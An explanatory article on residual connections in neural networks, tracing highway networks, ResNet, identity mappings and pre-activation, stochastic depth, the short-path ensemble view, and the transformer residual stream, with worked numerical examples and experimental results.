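# Residual connections and how they have been understood, from ResNet (2015) to the transformer's residual stream

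## What a residual connection is, and four accounts of what it does

A residual connection adds the input of a group of neural network layers to that group's output. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used these connections to train image classifiers of up to 152 layers, when the leading image networks had between sixteen and thirty. Their design, ResNet, won that year's ImageNet classification contest. Its forerunners include the highway networks of the same year, which put a learned gate on the connection. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, have used residual connections since 2017, and *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes them as a core design principle of both families of network.

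A residual connection performs a single addition, but researchers have given several accounts of what it does for a network. These accounts lead to different expectations about what happens when someone takes a trained network apart.

### Layers, gradients and depth

A neural network is a chain of functions with adjustable numbers called weights. Each function is a layer, and the number of layers is the network's depth. A typical layer multiplies its input vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without the nonlinear step, a chain of any length would be equivalent to a single linear function.

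Training begins with random weights and adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats. Fleuret writes in *The Little Book of Deep Learning* that this usually takes on the order of several million steps.

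Training error is the share of training examples that a network gets wrong, and test error is the same share on examples held back from training. A network with low training error and high test error has overfitted, meaning it has learned accidental features of its training examples. High training error means that the network has failed to fit even the examples it was trained on. Kaiming He and colleagues found this second problem in plain networks, which stack layers without residual connections. Past a certain depth, adding layers raised the training error, a problem they called degradation.

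Backpropagation computes the gradient by running the network forward from input to loss, then working backward layer by layer with the chain rule. At each layer it multiplies the gradient at the layer's output by the layer's own derivative, so the gradient that reaches the first layer contains one factor for every layer above it. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) traces a classic difficulty of deep networks to this product. If each of fifty layers multiplies the gradient by 0.9, the first layer receives only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, of the original signal and hardly learns, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. If the factor is 1.1, the product is about 117 and the gradient explodes. In a real network the factors are matrices and differ from layer to layer, but they compound in the same way.

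Textbooks, including Fleuret's, often credit residual connections with solving the vanishing gradient problem. The textbook chapter *Residual Networks* warns against attributing degradation to vanishing gradients, because the plain networks of 2015 still degraded even though their normalisation layers kept gradients at a healthy size.

### One addition, worked through

A residual block consists of some layers, which together compute a function F, and the link that bypasses them. Its output is

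y = x + F(x).

The connection is called residual because the layers only have to supply the remainder, F(x) = H(x) − x, where H(x) is the best output for the block. When F is zero, the block copies its input, whereas a plain block, y = F(x), would have to learn weights that reproduce x. The link has no weights and adds almost no computation, but x and F(x) must be the same size. Where a network changes size, He and colleagues multiply x by a matrix on the link, y = F(x) + Wx, so that the two match.

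Single numbers are enough to show how blocks combine. Let the input be 4 and let three blocks follow one another:

| Block | Input | What F computes | Addition | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | half the input | +2 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | the excess over 4, or 0 if there is none | +2 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | minus a quarter of the input | −2 | 6 |

The three blocks add 2, 2 and −2 to the input of 4, so the output is 6. Without the links, the same three functions turn 4 into 2, then 0, then 0. That plain chain returns 0 for every input from 0 to 8, so its gradient at 4 is 0. With the links, the derivative of each block is 1 plus the slope of its F. The three derivatives are 1.5, 2 and 0.75, so the gradient from input to output is their product, 2.25.

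He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, wrote the general rule. After n blocks the running value is

xₙ = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₁) + … + Fₙ(xₙ₋₁),

whereas a plain network, leaving its nonlinear steps aside, multiplies its input by one matrix after another.

The sum is exact, but its terms are not independent. If we remove the second block's F in the example but keep its link, crossing out one "+2" would give an output of 4. The actual output is 4.5, because the third block now receives 6 instead of 8 and subtracts only 1.5. Several of the disputes about residual networks depend on how strong this effect is in networks of realistic size.

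### The running sum in a ResNet

An image enters a ResNet as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3×3, across the grids, applies the same weights at every position, and produces a new set of channels.

ResNet-50, a widely used version, starts with one such layer and a pooling step that shrinks the grid to 56 by 56. Sixteen residual blocks follow, in four stages of three, four, six and three. Each block has three convolutions. The first cuts the number of channels (from 256 to 64 in most blocks of the first stage), the second applies a three-by-three filter to the reduced set, and the third restores the full number. This saves a lot of computation, because the number of operations in a convolution grows with the square of the channel count. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard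 mean and spread, follows every convolution. After the last stage, the network averages each channel over the grid, and a final layer turns the 2,048 averages into scores for 1,000 classes.

Within a stage every block has the same width, so a block's input and output can be added directly. The network downsamples between stages. The first block of each later stage halves the height and width of the grid and doubles the number of channels, from 256 in the first stage to 2,048 in the fourth. The link around such a block cannot copy its input, so it applies a small convolution that mixes the old channels into new ones.

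The running sum in a ResNet is therefore the stack of channels that passes along the links, and it is unbroken only within a stage. The original design also interrupts the sum by applying ReLU after each addition, which sets any negative entries to zero before the next block begins. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* moved the ReLU and the normalisation inside F, leaving addition as the only operation on the link. Even then, as He and colleagues note, the equation for the sum does not strictly hold across the few blocks that change size.

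### The running sum in a transformer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. It then carries one vector per token position, and the vector's width stays the same throughout.

Two kinds of sublayer alternate. An attention sublayer computes, for each position, a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, and uses them to average vectors derived from those positions. This is how information moves from one token to another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer works on each position separately, with two matrix multiplications and a nonlinear function between them. Every sublayer has its own residual connection, which makes each a residual block in its own right. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, set out the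 steps of what is now the usual arrangement, the pre-norm transformer. For the vector x at one position they come to

u = x + Attention(LN(x)), and then x′ = u + MLP(LN(u)),

where the attention step also draws on the normalised vectors at other positions. LN stands for layer normalisation: subtract the mean of the vector's entries, divide by their standard deviation, and apply a learned scale and shift. After the last sublayer comes one more normalisation. Then a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the logits give the probabilities of the next token.

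The original transformer of 2017 normalised after the addition, LN(x + F(x)), and so rescaled the entire sum at every sublayer. Pre-norm, x + F(LN(x)), normalises only the sublayer's input. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls it the current standard because it makes training more stable. However, the sum itself is no longer rescaled at each sublayer. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), it can grow exponentially over the layers, so that an addition of fixed size changes it proportionally less. *Peri-LN* (2025) examines a newer arrangement, x + LN(F(LN(x))), which also normalises each sublayer's output. This controls the size of each addition but still doesn't normalise the sum.

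In a pre-norm transformer, the running sum is called the residual stream. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers with two sublayers each, so the final stream vector at any position is the embedding plus 192 additions. No downsampling or nonlinear function interrupts the sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as unusual among neural networks, even compared with ResNets. It also shows that an attention sublayer's addition splits further, into one term for each of its parallel attention heads. Since the unembedding is linear, the logits split into the same terms. However, the final normalisation divides by the spread of the whole sum, which every block affects, so the split is exact only for a fixed value of that divisor.

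### Four readings

The four accounts, or readings, appeared over six years.

- On the optimisation reading, which comes from the original ResNet paper, the addition makes deep networks easier to train, because a block has only to learn a correction and can fall back on copying its input. The reading concerns the search for good weights and leaves open how the finished network works.
- Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed the short-path reading, in which n blocks form 2ⁿ paths from input to output, one for every way of entering some blocks and skipping the rest (eight paths in the example above). The short paths carry most of the gradient in training, and the paths depend on one another so weakly that the network resembles an ensemble, a group of models that pool their answers.
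- Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, gave the refinement reading: the blocks of a stage all estimate the same features, and each improves on the estimate it receives. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, restated it in terms of the loss, with each block tending to move the running sum in a direction that lowers it.
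- The shared-channel reading, from Elhage and colleagues, treats the residual stream as a channel that does no processing itself, to which every component adds its output through one matrix and from which it takes its input through another. Two components many layers apart can thus connect directly, and the product of their matrices, their virtual weights, describes the connection.

*Muon as a Residual Connection* divides the accounts differently, into identity mappings, path ensembles and a dynamical-systems view, in which x + F(x) is one step in the numerical solution of a differential equation. The dynamical-systems view closely resembles refinement, since in both a state changes gradually as depth increases.

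### Tests that can separate them

All four accounts start from the same equation, so algebra alone is not enough to choose between them. Experiments that disable parts of a trained network, or intervene on it in other ways, can help more.

One way to test these accounts is to delete a block by setting its F to zero while keeping its skip connection. The short-path account predicts slight damage that grows smoothly as more blocks are deleted, because deleting one block leaves half of the paths intact. The refinement account also predicts slight damage, only a rougher estimate, unless the block opens a new stage. The shared-channel account predicts that the damage will depend on how much later components rely on what the block added, so it could be anywhere from slight to nearly total.

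Reordering blocks, or running one twice, is a harder test of the accounts. If blocks are steps of refinement, swapping two neighbours should do little harm, and repeating one might do none. If one block supplies what another needs, putting the second before the first should break that link. On the short-path account, a swap removes some paths and creates others that were never trained, so the error should rise with the amount of shuffling.

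A third test is to stop the network midway and convert the unfinished sum into a prediction. The logit lens does this for transformers by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to an intermediate stream vector. If the refinement account is right, the result should be a recognisable guess that improves with depth. The shared-channel account is compatible with such a guess but does not require it, because the stream may hold information that only later blocks use, in directions that barely affect the unembedding's output.

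The most specific test traces or edits what one component passes to another. For example, a researcher can remove one block's contribution from the input of a single later block and leave it in place everywhere else. If the shared-channel reading is right, behaviour that depends on that connection should change and most other behaviour should not. The short-path and refinement readings predict little about individual connections. The optimisation reading makes no firm prediction for any of these interventions, and testing it requires training networks with and without residual connections.

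The choice of reading matters in interpretability, the study of how trained networks reach their outputs. Elhage and colleagues took up this work partly in the hope of explaining, and eventually anticipating, safety problems in language models. Interpretability tools rely on assumptions from one reading or another. If the logit lens returns nonsense halfway through a model, someone who assumes refinement will conclude that the model has not yet formed a guess. On the shared-channel reading, the answer may already be present in a form that later layers have yet to convert. Similarly, if removing a block changes nothing, the block may be idle, or a later block may have made up for the loss. In the three-block example, crossing out the second addition would by itself have lowered the output by 2, but the third block's response restored 0.5.

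## The degradation problem and the identity shortcut, 2015 to 2016

### Highway networks

Seven months before ResNet, *Highway Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015) showed how to train a 100-layer network with ordinary gradient descent. The idea came from the long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network that Schmidhuber had designed with Sepp Hochreiter in the 1990s. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time, using the same weights at every step. Over a long sequence, its gradient picks up a factor at each step, as a deep network's gradient does at each layer. The LSTM passes a memory from one step to the next and uses gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1, to control what enters the memory and what stays. Highway networks use similar gates to control what passes from one layer to the next.

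A plain layer computes y = H(x), where H is the usual matrix multiplication followed by a nonlinear function. A highway layer computes

y = T(x) · H(x) + (1 − T(x)) · x,

where the dots multiply entry by entry. The transform gate T(x) is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, which the layer computes from its input with a second set of weights: T(x) = σ(Wx + b). The sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into that range. Where an entry of T is near 1, the layer outputs the transformed value. Where it is near 0, the layer copies its input, and the gradient passes back through the copy almost unchanged.

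The bias b determines how open the gates are when training starts. Srivastava and colleagues set it to a negative number, again following LSTM practice. With b = −3, for example, T starts at about 0.05, so each layer initially copies its input with a weight of about 0.95 and copies less only as training changes the gates.

In their main experiment, they trained plain and highway networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Highway networks need extra weights for their gates, so the plain networks had wider layers, 71 units against 50, to keep the number of parameters about equal. The fuller paper that followed, *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), tried 100 random training settings for each kind of network and compared the best. Plain networks did very well at 10 and 20 layers and much worse beyond that. Highway networks of 50 and 100 layers did about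 as well as the shallow ones, and at 100 layers their training loss was less than a hundredth of the plain network's.

The two papers give weaker evidence for the greatest depths they mention. A 900-layer network was still training, without any sign of trouble, when the first report appeared, and the later paper adds only that training did not stall in pilot runs of networks with more than 1,000 layers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their best highway network had 19 layers and classified 92.5% of the test images correctly. A 32-layer network with about half as many parameters reached 91.2%. Highway networks had made it possible to train very deep networks, but there was not yet evidence that the extra depth improved accuracy.

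In trained 50-layer networks, many entries stayed constant over long runs of layers, and different inputs opened different gates. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that the gates were part of the network's computation as well as an aid to training.

### A deeper network should be no worse

Kaiming He and Jian Sun, two of the four researchers behind ResNet, had run into the same problem a year earlier in *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost* (2014). They took an ImageNet classifier with nine convolutional layers and added more layers like its last one. Top-1 error, the share of images that the network's first guess gets wrong, fell from 34.5% to 33.9% with four extra layers, then rose to 34.2% with eight. The rise was small, but training error also clearly rose, which ruled out overfitting.

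The ResNet paper explains why this result is odd. A trained shallow network can be made deeper by inserting layers that copy their input. The deeper network computes the same function, so it has the same training error. The best weights for the deeper network must therefore be at least as good as the best weights for the shallower one. If the deeper network ends training with a higher error, the training procedure has failed to find those weights.

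The argument depends on plain layers being able to copy their input, which convolutional layers can do. A 3×3 filter with a 1 at its centre and zeros elsewhere reproduces a channel. ReLU leaves the copy unchanged because the values come from an earlier ReLU and are already non-negative. Batch normalisation rescales the values, but Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, gave it a learned scale and shift so that it could undo this and pass them through unchanged.

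Kaiming He and colleagues tested plain networks of 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10. The 56-layer network had higher training and test error than the 20-layer one. A plain network of 110 layers had an error above 60%, compared with 90% for random guessing. With residual connections, test error instead fell with depth, from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.97% at 56.

They repeated the comparison on ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The top-1 errors on the validation images, which they held back from training, were:

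| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| Residual | 27.88% | 25.03% |

The plain 34-layer network had a higher training error than the plain 18-layer one throughout training. Adding residual connections improved the 34-layer network. This improvement can't come from a larger model, because the connections added no parameters in this comparison. Where the number of channels grew, they filled the new ones with zeros. At 18 layers, the connections made almost no difference to the final error, although the residual network reached it sooner.

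Greater depth continued to help on ImageNet, where top-1 error was 22.85% at 50 layers, 21.75% at 101 and 21.43% at 152. On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer network averaged 6.61% error over five runs, after a brief warm-up at a lower learning rate (the size of each training step). Residual connections made even a 1,202-layer network trainable, with training error below 0.1%, but its test error was higher than the 110-layer network's, at 7.93%. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since the larger network had 19.4 million parameters for 50,000 training images.

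### How a residual block differs from a highway layer

A highway layer with both multipliers fixed at 1 would be a residual block, y = H(x) + x. The highway networks of 2015 could not take this form because they multiplied H(x) by T and x by 1 − T. Each layer therefore computed a weighted average of the two, copying less of x as it gave more weight to H(x). He and colleagues stressed that a highway gate can block the input, whereas a residual connection always passes all of it on.

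Credit for the idea is still disputed. In *Who invented deep residual learning?*, Schmidhuber (2025) gives a timeline of its development and describes a paper on the subject as the most cited scientific article of the century. Schmidhuber co-authored both highway papers and the LSTM paper, and so has a personal interest in who gets the credit. In 2026 the ResNet paper received the Longuet-Higgins Prize, which honours computer vision papers that have proved influential ten years later (IEEE Computer Society, 2026).

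### The cause that the ResNet paper left open

In the original ResNet paper, He and colleagues argued that vanishing gradients were "unlikely" to be the cause of degradation. Yet the textbook claim that ResNet solved the vanishing gradient problem is still current, and Liu and Goh (2025) repeat it in the abstract of *ResNet*.

Their plain networks used batch normalisation after every convolution. For each feature, this operation takes the mean μ and variance s² over a mini-batch (the small sample of examples used in one training step) and computes

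x̂ = (x − μ) / √(s² + ε), and then y = γx̂ + β,

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are the learned scale and shift. The normalised signal has a variance of about 1 at every layer, however deep the network, so it cannot fade on the way forward. Ioffe and Szegedy expected gradients to benefit too, because they would depend less on the scale of the weights. He and colleagues reported that they had checked the gradients in their plain networks and found healthy norms, meaning healthy overall sizes, though they did not publish the measurements. They also pointed out that the 34-layer plain network still worked fairly well. Its top-1 error of 28.54% was close to the 28.07% that they measured for VGG-16, a leading network of the previous year. If no gradient had reached its early layers, it would probably have done much worse.

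Later theory qualifies the claim about healthy gradients but does not support the textbook explanation. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) found that in deep fully connected networks without skip connections, batch normalisation makes gradients explode at initialisation, but that the range of gradient sizes shrinks dramatically after a single training step.

Kaiming He and colleagues conjectured that the degradation might arise because deep plain networks converge at exponentially low rates. They still saw degradation after training for three times as many iterations, and they left its cause to future work.

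### Preconditioning and small responses

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" (2015) hypothesizes that residual connections help by making some functions easier to learn, although a block without the connection can in principle represent the same functions. The clearest example is copying the input. Because a residual block outputs F(x) + x, gradient descent only has to push the weights of F toward zero.

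He and colleagues acknowledged that exact copying is rarely the best a block can do. But they argued that if the best function is closer to copying the input than to outputting zero, it is easier to find as a small correction to a copy than from scratch. They called this preconditioning, a term from numerical analysis for rewriting a problem so that a solver reaches the answer faster. For example, suppose a block has a single weight w that starts near 0, and the best output is 1.1x. In a plain block, y = wx, training must move w to 1.1, but in a residual block, y = x + wx, it only needs to move w to 0.1.

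"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" measured the standard deviation of each layer's output, after batch normalisation and before any ReLU or addition, in networks trained on CIFAR-10. It was generally smaller in residual networks than in plain ones. Among residual networks of 20, 56 and 110 layers, the deeper ones had smaller values. Each layer of a deep residual network therefore tends to change its input only a little.

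The smaller outputs of residual layers fit the hypothesis that residual networks are easier to train because the best function lies near the identity, but they are weak evidence for it. A plain layer has to carry the entire signal forward, so its output would be larger than a correction whatever made training easier. The outputs were also measured after normalisation, where the learned scale γ sets the spread of each channel, so the measurement largely reflects how small those scales became. It describes the weights that training found but does not show why they were easy to find. The comparison of training errors is better support, though it would look the same under other explanations of why the connections help.

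### The additive formula and its gradient

In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He and colleagues followed the signal through many blocks at once. Suppose that the link does nothing except pass its input to the addition, and that nothing happens to the sum afterwards. Writing xₘ for the running value after block m, the next two blocks give

xₘ₊₁ = xₘ + Fₘ₊₁(xₘ) and xₘ₊₂ = xₘ₊₁ + Fₘ₊₂(xₘ₊₁).

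Substituting the first equation into the second removes xₘ₊₁ from the copied term:

xₘ₊₂ = xₘ + Fₘ₊₁(xₘ) + Fₘ₊₂(xₘ₊₁).

Repeating the substitution up to any later block n gives

xₙ = xₘ + Fₘ₊₁(xₘ) + … + Fₙ(xₙ₋₁).

This is the running sum from the introduction, except that it can start at any block instead of only at the input.

The gradient follows from the chain rule. Let E be the loss and let S stand for the sum of the F terms between blocks m and n. Then

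∂E/∂xₘ = ∂E/∂xₙ · (1 + ∂S/∂xₘ).

The 1 comes from the copied xₘ. It means that the gradient at the later block reaches the earlier block in full, without passing through any weights. The other term adds the gradient that comes back through the blocks. The total could vanish only if ∂S/∂xₘ were −1, which He and colleagues thought unlikely to happen for every example in a mini-batch. The gradient is therefore unlikely to vanish even when the weights are very small, whereas in a plain network small weights would shrink it at every layer.

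The three-block example from the introduction can be used to check the formula. At an input of 4, the amounts the three blocks add have derivatives of 0.5, 1.5 and −0.75 with respect to that input. These sum to 1.25, so the formula gives 1 + 1.25 = 2.25, which matches the product of the blocks' derivatives, each taken with respect to the block's own input.

The formula does not prevent gradients from growing. If every F had a slope of 0.1, each block would multiply the gradient by 1 + 0.1, or 1.1, and over many blocks the gradient would explode.

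### Scaling and gating the shortcut

The 1 in the gradient formula remains only if the link passes its input on unchanged. Suppose each block multiplies the input by a constant λ before the addition, so that xₘ₊₁ = λxₘ + Fₘ₊₁(xₘ). The copied term then gains a factor of λ at each block, and λⁿ⁻ᵐ replaces the 1 in the gradient formula. Across the 54 blocks of the 110-layer ResNet, λ = 0.9 reduces the direct signal to about 0.3% of its original size, and λ = 1.1 multiplies it by about 170. A gate has a similar effect, but its multiplier varies with the input. A convolution on the link multiplies by a matrix at each block.

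He and colleagues tested these changes on the 110-layer network with CIFAR-10. They altered the shortcut in every block and took the median of five runs. In the table, g is a highway-style gate, and dropout sets randomly chosen entries to zero during training.

| On the link | On F | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| x unchanged | unchanged | 6.61% |
| no link (plain network) | unchanged | above 20% |
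| x halved | unchanged | above 20% |
| x halved | halved | 12.35% |
| x times 1 − g, best starting bias | times g | 8.70% |
| x times 1 − g, starting bias 0 | unchanged | 12.86% |
| x times 1 − g, starting bias −6 | unchanged | 6.91% |
| 1×1 convolution of x | unchanged | 12.22% |
| dropout of half of x | unchanged | above 20% |

None of the altered shortcuts did better than the identity shortcut. The closest had an error of 6.91% and started out nearly identical to it. With a starting bias of −6, its gate lets through about 99.75% of the input at each block, or about 87% over all 54 blocks. With a bias of 0, it lets through half at each block and almost nothing over all 54. The highway arrangement had an error of 8.70% with the same bias of −6, probably because a gate that keeps the shortcut open also multiplies the residual function F by nearly zero. With starting biases between 0 and −5,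 its error did not fall below 20%.

The gated and convolutional shortcuts have more parameters than an identity shortcut, and with suitable weights they can reproduce it exactly or almost exactly. They should therefore be able to fit the training data at least as well. Their training error was higher, so the difficulty lay in optimisation, as in the original argument about copying layers.

The effect of putting convolutions on the shortcut links also depends on depth. In the 34-layer ImageNet network, which has 16 blocks, He and colleagues had found that convolutions on every link gave a slightly lower error (24.19%) than convolutions on only the size-changing links (24.52%). In a network with 54 blocks, the same change nearly doubled the error on CIFAR-10. A small distortion that compounds from block to block would produce this pattern.

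The comparison is somewhat unfair to gates. Kaiming He and colleagues searched for the best starting bias but otherwise kept the original ResNet's training settings, and different settings might have narrowed the gap. Their explanation is also incomplete. The formula shows that scaling the link closes the gradient's direct route, so the gradient has to travel through the weight layers. But the same team had said in the 2015 paper that gradients in plain networks travelled through normalised weight layers without vanishing. Losing the direct route therefore doesn't by itself explain why networks with altered links train so badly.

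### Pre-activation and the 1,001-layer network

The original ResNet did not meet the second condition of the additive formula, because the ReLU after each addition set negative entries in the sum to zero. This had little effect in networks of up to 164 layers, because after some training the weights adjusted so that the sum rarely went below zero. With a thousand layers the truncation happened more often, and training error fell very slowly at first.

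He and colleagues tried several positions for the normalisation and the ReLU, keeping the components the same. Placing batch normalisation after the addition, where it rescales the running sum at every block, raised the error of the 110-layer network from 6.61% to 8.17%. Moving the last ReLU to the end of F meant that nothing altered the sum after the addition, but the error still rose to 7.84%. An F that ends in ReLU can't output negative numbers, so the blocks could never decrease the running sum.

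The order that worked best puts normalisation and ReLU at the start of F. A two-layer block then applies normalisation, ReLU and a convolution, repeats all three, and adds the result to its unchanged input. "Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks" calls this pre-activation. It lowered the error to 6.37% at 110 layers and from 5.93% to 5.46% at 164 layers. The pre-norm transformer has the same structure.

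The gain was much larger in a network of 1,001 layers, made of 333 three-layer blocks. Pre-activation lowered its error on CIFAR-10 from 7.61%, which was worse than the 164-layer network's, to 4.92%. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the error fell from 27.82% to 22.71%. The 4.62% CIFAR-10 error in the paper's abstract comes from the same pre-activation network trained with mini-batches of 64 images instead of 128. It is again a median of five runs, with a mean of 4.69%.

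Easier optimisation explains only part of the improvement from pre-activation. Pre-activation made the training loss of the 1,001-layer network fall much faster, but at 110 and 164 layers, the pre-activation networks ended with slightly higher training loss than the originals and lower test error. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed this to regularisation, arguing that pre-activation reduces overfitting by giving every weight layer a normalised input. On ImageNet, a 200-layer network with the original blocks had a lower training error than the 152-layer one but a higher validation error, 21.8% against 21.3%. Pre-activation reduced the 200-layer network's validation error to 20.7%. Since the original 200-layer network already had the lower training error, a better route for the gradient can't be the main reason for this gain.

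### What the optimisation reading predicts

If the optimisation reading is right, residual connections should matter more as networks get deeper, and the benefit should show up in the training error. Multiplying the signal on the shortcut should also do more harm when there are more blocks. The experiments of 2015 and 2016 support all three predictions. The reading also implies that residual connections are replaceable, because deep plain networks should do as well without them if a different initialisation or optimiser could find the good weights known to exist for those networks. Researchers working on trainability explored this possibility after 2017.

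The reading offers no firm prediction about the finished network, and the results of 2015 and 2016 do not supply one. Small responses might suggest that deleting a block would do little harm, but the size of an addition doesn't show how much later blocks depend on it. The additive formula doesn't show this either, because it holds whatever the F terms compute, whether the blocks all improve one estimate or each supply something different. The highway experiments had already produced a result that ease of training could not explain. Srivastava and colleagues closed the gates of one layer at a time in their trained 50-layer networks. Most layers of the MNIST network proved dispensable, but the CIFAR-100 network got noticeably worse when any one of its first 40 or so layers was closed.

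## Residual networks as collections of short paths, 2016

The highway networks in that experiment had gates, so training could close the gate on a layer that contributed little. A residual block has no gate and always adds its whole output. In 2016 two groups nonetheless removed entire blocks from residual networks, one during training and the other afterwards, and in both cases the networks still performed well.

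### Dropping blocks during training

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, wanted a network that would be short during training and deep at test time. For each mini-batch they switched off a random set of residual blocks and let the links carry the signal past them. In a network of L blocks, block number ℓ stayed on with probability

p = 1 − ℓ/(2L),

which falls from almost 1 at the first block to 0.5 at the last. Early blocks stayed on more often because later blocks build on their features. In the 110-layer ResNet, about 40 of the 54 blocks were active in an average step. At test time every block runs, but its output is multiplied by its p, to match the average contribution that later layers received in training.

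On CIFAR-10, stochastic depth cut the test error of the 110-layer network from 6.41% to 5.25% and training time by about 25%. The 1,202-layer network, which did worse than the 110-layer one under ordinary training, improved from 6.67% to 4.91%. Stochastic depth brought no gain on ImageNet, where a 152-layer network ended at 21.98% error with it and 21.78% without it.

Huang and colleagues gave two explanations. The first was that shorter networks pass stronger gradients to their early layers, and the measured gradients in the first block were larger throughout training. The second was that the method trains an ensemble. Each pattern of active and inactive blocks is a different network, so 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴ networks that share one set of weights. Every mini-batch trains one of them, and the rescaled test network combines them all.

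### The unravelled network

Veit and colleagues argued that a residual network resembles an ensemble even without random dropping. Their argument starts from three blocks with input x₀. Substituting each block's equation into the next gives

x₃ = x₂ + F₃(x₂)

= [x₁ + F₂(x₁)] + F₃(x₁ + F₂(x₁))

= [x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₀ + F₁(x₀))] + F₃(x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₀ + F₁(x₀))).

They drew the last line as a diagram with a separate branch for every route from x₀ to x₃, and called it the unravelled view. These routes are the eight paths mentioned in the introduction, and each additional block doubles their number. The 110-layer ResNet has 2⁵⁴ paths, or about 18 quadrillion, while a plain network has only one.

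The length of a path is the number of blocks it goes through. A network with n blocks has as many paths of length k as there are ways to choose k blocks out of n, which is the binomial coefficient C(n, k). Three blocks give one path of length 0, three of length 1, three of length 2 and one of length 3. With 54 blocks, the average length is 27, more than 95% of paths have lengths between 19 and 35, and only one path goes through all 54.

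### Deleting and shuffling blocks

If the paths depend on one another only weakly, a trained network should still work after many of them are removed. Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer pre-activation ResNet on CIFAR-10 without randomly dropping blocks. They then deleted one block at a time, keeping its skip connection, and measured the test error. For comparison, they trained a plain 15-layer VGG-style network with 128 channels in every layer, so that the remaining layers would still fit together after one was deleted.

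Deleting any layer of the VGG network raised its error to the level of random guessing, but deleting most blocks of the ResNet made no noticeable difference. Deleting a downsampling block raised the ResNet's error modestly. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet gave similar results, though its downsampling blocks mattered more.

The two networks differ in depth as well as in skip connections, so a 15-layer ResNet would have been a closer control. Still, the contrast is large, and the unravelled view offers a reason for it. Deleting a layer from the VGG network breaks its only path, while deleting a residual block leaves 2⁵³ of the 2⁵⁴ paths intact. But every block lies on exactly half of the paths, so the path count can't explain why deleting a downsampling block has a larger effect.

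Veit and colleagues next deleted several random blocks at once. The error rose smoothly with the number of deletions, as it does when an ensemble loses members. Deleting ten blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ paths, about a thousandth of the original number (Veit and colleagues give a millionth, but 2⁻¹⁰ is 1/1,024). With ten blocks deleted, the error was around 20%, roughly three times that of the intact network. With 20 deleted, performance dropped severely.

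They also shuffled the network by swapping random pairs of blocks of the same size, leaving the downsampling blocks in place. They measured the disorder with Kendall's tau, a correlation based on how many pairs of blocks are still in their original order. The error again rose smoothly as the disorder increased, as the short-path interpretation predicts. This result is harder to reconcile with a strict hierarchy, in which each block needs the previous block's finished output.

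### How much gradient each path carries

To find out which paths matter in training, Veit and colleagues measured the gradient along single paths of the trained network. They ran a batch of images forward through all 54 blocks. On the backward pass, they picked k blocks at random and sent the gradient only through F in those blocks and only through the link in the others. They recorded the size of the gradient at the input and repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each k.

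The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with path length. The total contribution of each length was the average gradient size at that length multiplied by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. Each block has two convolutional layers, so these "effective paths" are 10 to 34 layers deep.

To see how this can happen, suppose that every block on a path multiplies the gradient by r. Paths of length k then contribute C(54, k) · rᵏ in total, and the average length, weighted by contribution, is 54 · r/(1 + r). If r is ¼, the average is 10.8, and about 98% of the gradient comes from lengths 5 to 17, as in the experiment. Paths of length 27 are far more numerous, but their gradients are too small to matter. The shortest paths have larger gradients, but there are few of them.

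Veit and colleagues concluded that residual networks rely on paths short enough for the gradient to survive, rather than preserving it through their full depth. This shifts the emphasis of the gradient formula in "Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks" away from the 1, which stands for the direct route along the links. In the unravelled view, that route is the path of length 0. With r = ¼, it would supply less than a hundred-thousandth of the total gradient, and nearly all the rest would come from paths that enter about a fifth of the blocks.

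The measurement adds up the sizes of gradients from different paths and ignores their directions, even though the gradients may partly cancel. If their directions were unrelated, cancellation would most reduce the contribution of the path lengths with the most paths, and the effective paths would be even shorter. The measurement is also limited to a network that had finished training.

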